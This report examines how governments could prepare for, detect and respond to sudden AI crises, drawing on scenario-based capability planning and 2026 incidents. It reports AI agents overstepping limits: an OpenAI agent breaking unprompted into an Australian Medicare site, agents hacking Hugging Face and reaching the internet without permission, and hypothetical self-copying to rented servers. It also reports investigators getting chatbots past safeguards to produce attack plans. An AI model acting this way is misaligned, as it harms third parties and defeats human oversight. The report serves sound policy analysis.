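# How governments could respond to a sudden AI crisis, and whether they have the expertise to do it

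## What an AI crisis is and who would have to respond

An AI crisis is a sudden threat to public safety or national security that an advanced AI system causes or makes possible, and that needs a government decision within hours or weeks. People may be using the AI to attack someone, or the AI itself may have gone wrong. Most government work on AI risks has aimed at prevention. States have founded institutes to test new models, required developers to report serious incidents and updated their registers of national risks. Planning for when prevention fails is at an earlier stage. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government said it should promote adding AI to the existing incident-response procedures of public bodies and companies, so that a failing system does as little damage as possible to critical services (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

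Much of what people fear from AI would not be sudden. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* distinguishes acute risks, which are events severe enough to need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which are longer-term challenges that erode the economy, communities or national security. By this definition, job loss is a chronic risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to produce, expect evidence of AI's effects on employment to emerge gradually, which makes it hard even to decide when to introduce a policy. A government can spend a year designing a retraining scheme, but it would have far less time to respond if hospitals lost their computers. Acute risks are not necessarily worse, since mass unemployment could easily hurt more people than a cyberattack. The UK analysis also warns that chronic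 risks make acute ones more likely and more serious.

Another common vocabulary sorts events by harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as one in which it plausibly could. Near misses count as hazards. The most serious category is the "AI disaster", which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

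An event's place on this scale doesn't determine whether it is a crisis. Training a model on copyrighted text can qualify as an AI incident, because the definition covers intellectual property, but it doesn't call for an urgent government response. If someone publishes a reliable way to strip the safeguards from a public model with extensive knowledge of pathogens, that is only a hazard until somebody uses it. Yet *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes a case of this kind among three emergencies that the US government should plan for, along with a system that escapes human control and a foreign actor who steals a powerful model. The paper's criterion is that the threat is time-sensitive, which can be true before anyone has been harmed.

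### Misuse, loss of control and warning shots

Misuse is when people deliberately use an AI system to do harm. Suppose a criminal gang uses several hundred AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, to attack the control software of a country's water companies. By morning, eleven treatment works have shut down and the gang has sent a ransom note. The agents did what the gang wanted, and the police could arrest its members if they could find them.

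In a loss of control there may be no such people. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which general-purpose AI is running "outside of anyone's control" and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose a company gives an agent the job of speeding up its research. Without being told to, the agent copies itself to rented servers in four countries and opens new accounts faster than the server companies can close the old ones. The only sure way to stop it is to switch off data centres that banks and hospitals also depend on.

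This definition is demanding. It excludes an agent that slips its restrictions but is shut down within hours, because engineers regained control easily. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" in September 2026 after alarming reports of systems eluding their makers' control. Such reports can be true and serious without describing a loss of control in the strict sense.

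The distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible" matters even more to a government. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework on it. If control can still be regained, officials face a terrible decision about what to sacrifice, but if it can't, they can only limit the consequences and adapt. The international report's glossary blurs the distinction slightly by referring to "no clear path" back to control.

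Bengio and colleagues also set aside what they call passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they stop making important decisions themselves. That harm would be slow. Loss of control can overlap with misuse, since they say someone could deliberately design or instruct a system to escape control.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some of those whom Bengio and colleagues cite find human extinction plausible, while others think such outcomes are implausible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios weakly plausible and warns that overestimating them could distract regulators from more immediate and measurable harms. It still recommends that governments keep watching for the abilities these scenarios depend on, particularly as models become more autonomous.

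A warning shot is an incident serious enough to show that a larger danger is real, but limited enough to leave time to act on it. Suppose an amateur with no training in biology grows a dangerous pathogen with a chatbot's help and infects himself and three relatives. A hospital isolates all four, and the outbreak ends there. This example involves misuse, but an escaped AI agent that engineers caught in time could also be a warning shot. Such incidents are warnings because the same method could do much more harm next time. People can disagree about how much more, and so about whether a particular incident was a warning shot.

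### Why it matters which kind of model it is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so relatively few companies make them, and a government would have only those few to contact in a crisis.

Whether those people could help depends on who has the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers access over the internet, so it can watch for abuse, block an account, correct the model for all users at once or turn it off. A government that wants to stop a closed model can therefore go to the developer, though what it can demand depends on the law.

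An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Researchers can study it, poorer countries can build on it, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But once the weights are released, no one can shut down every copy. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers, but it doesn't affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix.

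An open-weight model cannot be recalled once it is released. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16, 2026, and the US government's testing centre has since completed an assessment of it. Such an assessment can help officials work out what to defend against, but it cannot undo the release. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that holds, a model that nobody can recall will fairly soon be able to do whatever a closed frontier model can do today.

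A stolen closed model can be more dangerous than an open one, because the thieves would have one of the most capable models and could remove its safeguards without the commercial and legal concerns that restrain a company.

Knowing which model the gang is using therefore helps officials early in their response to the water attack. If the model is closed, they can ask the developer to cut the gang off. If it is open-weight, they have to work on everything around the model, including the rented computers, the gang's accounts and the water companies' own networks.

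### The steps of a response

A government in this position has seven things to do, each of which answers a different question.

| Step | Question it answers | In the attack on the water companies |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Which crises should the government be ready for, and what has to exist beforehand? | Can staff run the works by hand? |
| Notice | Is something happening, and how serious is it? | Are eleven breakdowns one event? |
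| Attribute | Who or what caused it, and did anyone intend it? | Is it a gang, a foreign state, or an agent that nobody instructed? |
| Decide | Who is in charge, and what may they order? | Does the decision belong to the police, the water regulator or the head of government? |
| Contain | How can the government stop the harm from continuing or spreading? | Should it isolate the remaining works, cut off the servers, or both? |
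| Coordinate abroad | Which other governments need a warning, a request or a reassurance? | Who can act against servers in another country? |
| Reform | Which rules should change afterwards? | Should AI developers or water companies have new duties? |

Existing emergency procedures would apply to much of an AI crisis. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the response to a computer security incident into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In an abstract for a workshop run by NIST (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services calls this cycle proven but argues that every phase needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent.

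*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that China's Emergency Response Law also has four phases: preparing for emergencies and trying to prevent them, watching for early signs of one, responding to it, and rebuilding afterwards. Chinese authorities have used them for natural disasters, severe accidents and disease outbreaks, and the standards committee TC260 has adopted such a framework for AI emergencies.

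The longer list includes attribution, decision and foreign coordination as separate items. A company cleaning up its own network can treat these as minor, since it owns the machines and its managers can give the orders. A government facing an AI crisis may own none of the machines, and some may be abroad.

The steps will not come in order either. Officials may have to contain an incident long before they know who or what caused it, so planners value no-regret actions, which are worth taking whatever the cause. One example is putting the remaining water works under manual control, provided that the staff know how to run them that way. Planners also try to settle some decisions early by setting triggers, which are agreed facts or thresholds that activate a power, a duty or a plan.

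### What a government must be able to do, and what it has

Each step calls for particular abilities, and here Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) offer a helpful distinction in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. A capability, in their usage, is one specific thing that a government must be able to do. They write each one as a function applied to a target: contain a deployed model, say, or contain computing power. State capacity is how much of that a given government really possesses. (AI researchers also use "capability" for what a model can do, so the word can mislead anyone who reads both literatures.)

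A government's plan can list the capability to have a model taken offline in a single line. The capacity to do it consists of a legal power, an official who may use it at any hour, a working telephone number at the company, and an engineer who can check that the model is really off. Two governments can therefore list the same capabilities and differ enormously in capacity. Geography alone can create a difference because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, cutting off computing power is easier for the country where the computers are.

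They derive their list of capabilities by imagining a scenario and asking what governments would need to respond to it. For example, if an unreleased frontier model copied itself to rented cloud servers today, who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom should that agency consult, and what legal powers would it need? They leave to later work the question of whether any government has these capabilities.

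### The bodies involved

In the United States, the President discusses security and foreign policy with senior cabinet members and advisers at the National Security Council, and the council's White House staff coordinate the departments. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour tabletop exercise that the agency held with private companies, in which participants talked through their decisions in a simulated crisis.

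The American testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office as well. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

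In Britain, the Cabinet Office supports the Prime Minister, coordinates departments in an emergency and publishes the National Risk Register, the government's main public list of acute risks. Asked whether the next edition would include loss of control of AI, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in writing in February 2026 that all risks stay under review and that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models for the government and has worked jointly with its American counterpart.

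The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose AI under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. In China, the Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet, including online content, data and generative AI services offered to the public.

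## Choosing which crises to prepare for

No government can rehearse every crisis, so planners start with a few hypothetical scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues use four classes: AI-enabled cyberattack, AI-assisted biological attack, loss of control, and the use of AI to seize or concentrate power. Where they could, they chose scenarios with a clear triggering event or a tangible harm, because these make it easier to identify when the crisis begins and where a government could intervene.

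### Four kinds of crisis

The gang that attacked the water companies belongs in the first class. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK Government notes that AI can launch cyberattacks automatically, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. The government has added a cyberattack on water infrastructure to its list of national risks, after reports of attacks on the sector. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes AI-generated ransomware already on sale in underground marketplaces.

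In a biological attack, someone uses AI to help make or spread a pathogen. Engineers notice a failed water works within minutes, but a biological attack could go unnoticed for days because infected people may feel well at first. By the time doctors see a pattern, arresting the attacker won't stop the outbreak. *Are we ready?*, a House of Lords committee report of November 2026, quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, as saying that AI is "supercharging" risks ranging from cyberattacks to the development of biological weapons.

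The case for preparing for a loss of control rests largely on expert judgement. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reported a survey in which dozens of current and former US officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents work or have worked for the Defense Department. The survey is good evidence that some people with government experience are worried, but much weaker evidence that 10% is the right number.

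The fourth class covers people who use AI to take or keep power. A general planning a coup has always needed thousands of soldiers, censors and clerks to cooperate, and some of them might refuse. If AI agents could do most of that work, the general would need far fewer willing people. This class is hard for a government to plan for because its own members may be the plotters and may control the agency meant to respond. Courts, legislatures and military commanders would need ways to act without the executive's permission.

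### Evidence that misuse is feasible

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help a terrorist. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, two of the chatbots produced plans for a bombing intended to kill many people, and the other two produced plans for physical attacks on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. The chatbots' safeguards reacted every time, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. The investigators concluded that the plans were viable after checking them through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

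None of the information was new, but the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and four tests by professional investigators can't establish how often an ordinary extremist would succeed. The tests also aren't evidence about biological attacks, because none of the plans involved a pathogen and such an attack requires laboratory skill as well as a plan.

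The four companies largely replied that they were still improving their safeguards, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation and will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, plans to hold one of its first hearings on AI risks.

Some attackers have already used chatbots. ASIS International lists a man who asked ChatGPT for guidance before he blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas in January 2025, and a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates that May. Either might have attacked without a chatbot. Police and hospitals also know how to handle attacks of this size, so these cases give planners evidence that misuse happens but teach them very little about how to respond to a national AI crisis.

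### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

Governments usually rank scenarios by how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, then concentrate on the risks that score high on both. Britain does this in a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The 2026 register has 95 entries, according to the UK Government.

The department responsible for each risk writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. It then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within five years, or within two years for malicious acts, because threats from people change faster. Likelihood is scored from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%). For malicious acts, officials weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets,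 according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). Impact is also scored from 1 to 5, based on seven kinds of harm that include deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen has the highest impact score and a likelihood of between 5% and 25%.

This system can exclude an AI crisis in several ways. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as well as any with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. By the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office had extended the time limit to five years for non-malicious risks, because it judged that officials could assess those with confidence over a longer period. An AI agent that escaped without anyone intending it would presumably count as an accident and fall under the five-year limit, while the limit for misuse is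 still two years.

Two years is a short time to write a law, hire engineers and run exercises. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* debate (2023), the astronomer Lord Rees objected that it isn't enough to assess a threat's likelihood over the next two years when the threat may be growing every year, as he believed engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks were. He suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead.

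The likelihood floor need not exclude a loss of control of AI. If officials accepted a 10% chance of this happening over a century and spread it evenly, the chance would be about 0.1% a year, a hundred times the floor. Over five years it would be about 0.5%, which would score 2 out of 5. It is harder to get a department to endorse any number. If its experts think the chance is one in a million, or that nobody can know it, the scenario is never ranked.

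A bigger reason AI is left out of the register is that the UK Government classifies it as a chronic risk and so assesses it by a separate method. Departments must still show how chronic risks make sudden emergencies worse. This works reasonably well for misuse, because an AI-enabled cyberattack can enter the register as a more severe cyberattack, but there is no comparable entry for a model that has escaped its developer. The guide's account of the new risks for 2026 includes digital failures and disruption to data infrastructure, but not loss of control.

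### How planning for influenza went wrong

COVID-19 exposed a different weakness, because Britain had identified the risk of a pandemic but was still unprepared for one. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 House of Lords report, notes that a pandemic had been among the country's most significant identified risks for over a decade, and that officials thought other countries regarded the British system as a model.

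The UK planned for too narrow a range of pandemics. In *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office acknowledges that the reasonable worst case was based on influenza. Planners expected other viruses to do much less harm. Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords (2023) that his committee had heard of advice that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. Some 211,000 had died by the time he spoke. Mengesha and colleagues point out that planners preparing for influenza also failed to anticipate how readily people without symptoms would pass on the new virus. Isolating the sick doesn't work well as a first step if many of the people spreading the disease have no symptoms.

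A government could make the same mistake with AI. It might prepare carefully for an AI-enabled cyberattack that it could stop by having one American company switch off its model, then face one that uses an open-weight model running on thousands of private machines.

Since the pandemic, Britain has expanded its pandemic scenario to cover all five routes of transmission, and the government now tries to prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. It also checks its own preparedness through an internal National Capabilities Assessment. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities and was the first to have a team dedicated to challenging its findings.

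Mengesha and colleagues call this assessment the only route now open for Britain to prepare for an acute AI crisis. But according to the Cabinet Office, assessors measure preparedness against the existing reasonable worst-case scenarios. If none of those includes an escaped model, assessors could conclude that Britain can get water to its hospitals without checking whether it can shut down rented servers. The Cabinet Office is reviewing the underlying method, partly so that it can consider several scenarios for each risk, and expects to make changes from 2027.

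### Starting from capabilities instead

In capability-based planning, a government invests first in whatever is useful across many possible crises, so planners don't need to decide which crisis is most likely.

Governments need a balanced collection of scenarios. The US Department of Homeland Security based its 2007 Target Capabilities List on 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve of them concerned terrorism, so the list leaned heavily towards that threat. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this kind of imbalance by building each class of scenarios around three yes-or-no distinctions, which they call axes.

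| Class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI, or access to it, concentrated or diffuse? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Seizure of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Does AI take the decisive action without human approval? |
| Biological attack or accident | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Is the AI, or access to it, concentrated or diffuse? |
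| Cyberattack or accident | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the AI, or access to it, concentrated or diffuse? | Does AI take the decisive action without human approval? |

Three axes with two values each give eight combinations, and the aim is one scenario for each. In the biological class, one combination is a deliberate attack by a person using a widely available tool. Another is an accident at a licensed laboratory that has sole access to a more powerful tool. If several scenarios fit a combination, the authors choose the most severe. Four classes would make 32 scenarios, but the library has only 28 or 29 (the paper gives both figures).

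The authors then list 65 capabilities, such as containing computing power or verifying a model, and design a rating for each capability in each scenario. Three questions, which they call gates, have yes-or-no answers:

- *Applicable:* does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- *Deployable:* could a competent government improvise it in time, without having prepared?
- *Necessary:* would the response fail without it, because nothing could realistically take its place?

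Two further ratings, for effectiveness and side effects (or "externalities"), run from 1 to 3. Effectiveness ranges from negligible to major, meaning that the action changes the course of the crisis. Side effects range from low, meaning that the action takes only money and effort, to severe, meaning that its harm lasts for years after the action ends or falls on people whom the crisis hardly threatened.

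### A model on rented servers

One example is the frontier model that copied itself to rented cloud servers. Mengesha and colleagues published no ratings for this case, so the scores here are only illustrative. The copies are diffuse, the harm is tangible because the copies overload servers that businesses depend on, and the AI hasn't begun to improve itself. The relevant capability is containing computing power, which here means making the cloud companies cut off the servers.

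A rater first divides the scenario into points in time. In the first hour, the model copies itself and nobody notices. After six hours, the developer discovers the escape and calls the government. By the second day, there are copies in four countries. At each point the rater asks whether the need has arisen, whether a well-meaning government that already had the capability would know to use it, and whether the action could reach its target. The government doesn't know until six hours in, when all the copies are still with two domestic cloud companies, so the rater scores the action as if the government took it then.

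Cutting off the servers would probably stop most copies but might miss some, so it gets 2 for effectiveness. It is necessary because the developer can't switch off machines that belong to someone else. Other customers of the same servers would lose service for a day or two, so it gets 2 for side effects. The rater then judges whether a government could improvise the action before it became less effective or more damaging. If officials would still be looking for a legal power and the right person to call at that point, it can't be improvised. The capability stays on the list, but someone has to build it beforehand.

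The final step is to choose a decision rule based on what a government cares about most. Some rules also use the scenario's severity, rated from 1 for a national emergency to 3 for a threat to humanity's existence. Suppose the escape is rated 1.

| Decision rule | What a capability needs | Would the server cut-off pass? |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of at most 2 | Yes |
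| Decisive-only | Effectiveness of 3, side effects of at most 2 | No |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of 1 | No |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 | Yes |
| Worst-case | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2, severity of 3 | No |

A capability's overall result under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. Changing one detail of a scenario can change whether it passes. If the same servers also ran hospitals that the escaped model didn't threaten, the side effects would rise to 3 and the cut-off would fail the no-regret rule. It would still pass the load-bearing rule, which doesn't include side effects. A government that adopts one of these rules is therefore also deciding how much harm to bystanders it would accept.

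### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. They rated each one at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of outside experts. They call the results "arguably underpowered" and say they don't hold them strongly.

Two capabilities ranked at or near the top under almost every rule: getting the government's own institutions moving, and acting jointly with other countries. The authors suggest that if this holds up, a government could start preparing before it has agreed on how likely each crisis is or how much risk it will accept. But the rules may agree partly because of how they are set. Four of the five require the same minimum effectiveness of 2, so a capability that helps a little in many crises will do well under most of them. Coordination is useful in almost every crisis but rarely ends one by itself.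 Under the decisive-only rule, which requires a 3, mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios, or about one of the 28. Containing a model's deployment passed in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

The ratings suggest that a government would mostly have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for seizures of power, against 38% for biological and 36% for cyber scenarios. This difference is plausible, since governments already have public health agencies and cyber response teams but have never had to recapture an escaped model. That lack of experience also means the raters had the least evidence for the scenarios with the largest gaps.

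Loss of control also looked the most demanding class because some of its scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, lacking any one of the 12 could defeat a government's response, even if it had the rest. In contrast, a scenario called "Winning the AGI Race" had no indispensable capability. The authors think this may mean that their list is incomplete, or that an emergency response can't solve the problem.

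The paper leaves out triggers, so it offers no guidance on when a government should start paying for something it doesn't yet need. Finishing the matrix would take 1,820 ratings (65 × 28) for each full set of answers. The paper reports a test of whether language models could do some of this work, but says someone would first have to check the models' ratings against expert judgement.

### The case for keeping forecasts

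Planners should still consider how likely each scenario is, even though experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ enormously and the influenza scenario shows the risk of trusting a single expectation. A government that refuses to weight its scenarios still weights them implicitly, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. If each of the four classes contains eight scenarios, a seizure of power counts for as much as a cyberattack, whatever anyone believes about their likelihood.

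Suppose a government can afford either a system for cutting off cloud servers or training for water company staff in running the works by hand. The cut-off system helps in six of eight loss-of-control scenarios and two of eight cyber scenarios. The training helps in one loss-of-control scenario and six cyber scenarios. If every scenario counts equally, the cut-off system scores higher, by eight to seven. If officials believe a cyber crisis is four times as likely as a loss-of-control crisis, each cyber scenario counts four times, and the training scores higher, by 25 to 14.

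Lord Rees, who had wanted the House of Lords to look 20 years ahead, also called for a more rigorous assessment of which scenarios are most probable, because resources for precautions are limited. Mengesha and colleagues' method ranks priorities, but a finance ministry needs more than a ranking to divide a budget.

The choice also depends on how fast officials expect AI to progress. Mengesha and colleagues compared their library of scenarios with five possible worlds for 2030 described by the UK's Government Office for Science. Every scenario fitted at least two of these worlds, but most didn't fit "Slow Burn", and the library as a whole suited "Take-off" better. An official who thinks slow progress is much more likely has a reason to spend less on these capabilities now, or at least to delay spending.

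Planners can combine the two approaches by using forecasts to test their priorities rather than to pick the one crisis they expect. They can rank the capabilities once with equal weights, again with the weights of someone who worries mainly about cyberattacks, and a third time with those of someone who fears loss of control. A capability that stays near the top each time is safe to buy early. Where the order changes, as it does for the cloud cut-off and the water staff, the choice depends on the forecast, and officials should say openly which forecast they are relying on.

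## Noticing an incident and rating how serious it is

A government can't use its plans until someone notices an incident. In 2026 several governments learned of AI incidents months late, and one of these cases is unusually well documented.

### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Nobody had told it to break into anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament, reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian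 health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles describing the data as "not particularly sensitive".

OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare breach at the time. It began reviewing its old training and test runs after other OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and its security team had recorded the breach by August 12. It told nobody in Australia until September 10. OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating so that it could send a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

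The warning was an email about a "security vulnerability", sent to Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend they began testing whether the flaw was real. On September 15 they confirmed it and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on September 19, and Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on September 22.

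| Delay | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Until OpenAI noticed what its agent had done | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| Until OpenAI told Services Australia | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| Until the news reached the Prime Minister's office | September 10 to September 19 | 9 |

More than half of the 92 days passed before anyone at OpenAI knew about the incident. A legal deadline for reporting wouldn't have shortened that period, because a company can't report an incident before noticing it.

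The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), criticises both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure. It also finds that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious cyber activity, and that they were unsuited to identifying something this new. The emails support this finding. Once staff had read the email, they first worked on whether the website had a flaw, a sensible question about a reported vulnerability. It took longer for anyone senior to consider what it meant that a company's AI had found the flaw and used it without being instructed to.

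### What each source of warning misses

The developer of a closed model can usually see what the model is doing better than anyone else can. According to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases of its models hacking outside organisations. But a company can only report what it looks for, and without a legal duty to report, it also chooses when to disclose. Google disclosed in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people are doing with their copies.

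Governments can also test models themselves. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating a framework for federal vetting of powerful models on national security grounds. Testing before release shows officials what a model could do, which helps them prepare, but not what an agent is currently doing. It can also miss models that aren't meant for release, such as the OpenAI research model that was the main model involved in the Hugging Face intrusion.

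Officials can watch their own networks for intruders, but Australian security agencies didn't detect the Medicare breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese asked an inquiry to find out why. Canada also depended on an outsider, the research lab Transluce, which told the government on September 28 that AI agents had apparently tried to hack the national library and archives on May 28 and June 9. The attempts seem to have failed, and the government said it had found no sign of a compromise. An agency that monitors only government networks will also miss attacks on private companies, which run much of a country's critical infrastructure.

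In a biological attack, the first warning might come from doctors, laboratories or wastewater tests. These can detect an outbreak whatever caused it, so they are useful even if the attacker used an AI model that no company monitors. But the warning comes late, and a blood sample doesn't show whether an AI model helped to make the pathogen. Doctors could treat patients for weeks before anyone thought to ask an AI company to keep its records.

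Employees may know about problems that their company hasn't disclosed. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that "related incidents have been happening for a while" at the company. The employee spoke to a magazine, and only after the Hugging Face case was public. Potential whistleblowers may also know too little of the story to recognise its importance. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The people who led the response to a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant what the team had seen was.

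Victims may be the first to notice an incident. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and had reported it to law enforcement by July 16, without knowing whose AI was responsible, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI received the alert that led it to its own agents on July 19, eight days after they had first got into Hugging Face's servers. It connected the alert to the intrusion on July 20 and announced its involvement the next day. The White House was monitoring the case by July 23, according to Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026).

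Few victims are as well equipped as Hugging Face, which uses language models to sort its security alerts. The manager of a small waterworks might see only that the pumps have stopped, and would probably call an engineer. If ten other managers did the same that night, each would be dealing with a single breakdown and would have no reason to suspect a national attack. The pattern would be visible only to someone who received all eleven reports.

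### The reporting laws and their deadlines

Several laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

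| Law | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Originally due in August 2026 |
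| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most powerful general-purpose models) | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, so Article 73 would cover little until those rules took effect. In any case, an incident involving a frontier model is more likely to fall under Article 55, which sets no fixed number of days for reporting it.

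The American laws also set high thresholds for reporting. According to Booth, both require a report only if an incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face intrusion. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told Booth that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, said that the version the legislature originally passed would have covered the intrusion.

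If the Medicare breach had qualified, the deadline would have run from August 12, when OpenAI recorded it. A 15-day limit would have brought the email forward from September 10 to August 27, and a 72-hour limit to August 15. If the government had still taken nine days to pass the news up, the Prime Minister's office would have heard 78 or 66 days after the breach instead of 92, which is sooner but still too late for an emergency response.

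The deadlines look even worse for a crisis that changes within a week. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and OpenAI began shutting down the test runs responsible on July 19. A 15-day deadline starting on July 19 would have expired on August 3, and even a 72-hour deadline would have expired after the intrusion was over. Deliberate attackers could be faster. *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* (2026), guidance from the Australian government, warns that they may use AI to turn a newly found weakness into a working attack "within hours" and hit many victims at once.

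California's 24-hour limit is the only one in the table that comes close to this speed. But it depends on the developer recognising that lives are at risk, which may be far from obvious on the first day.

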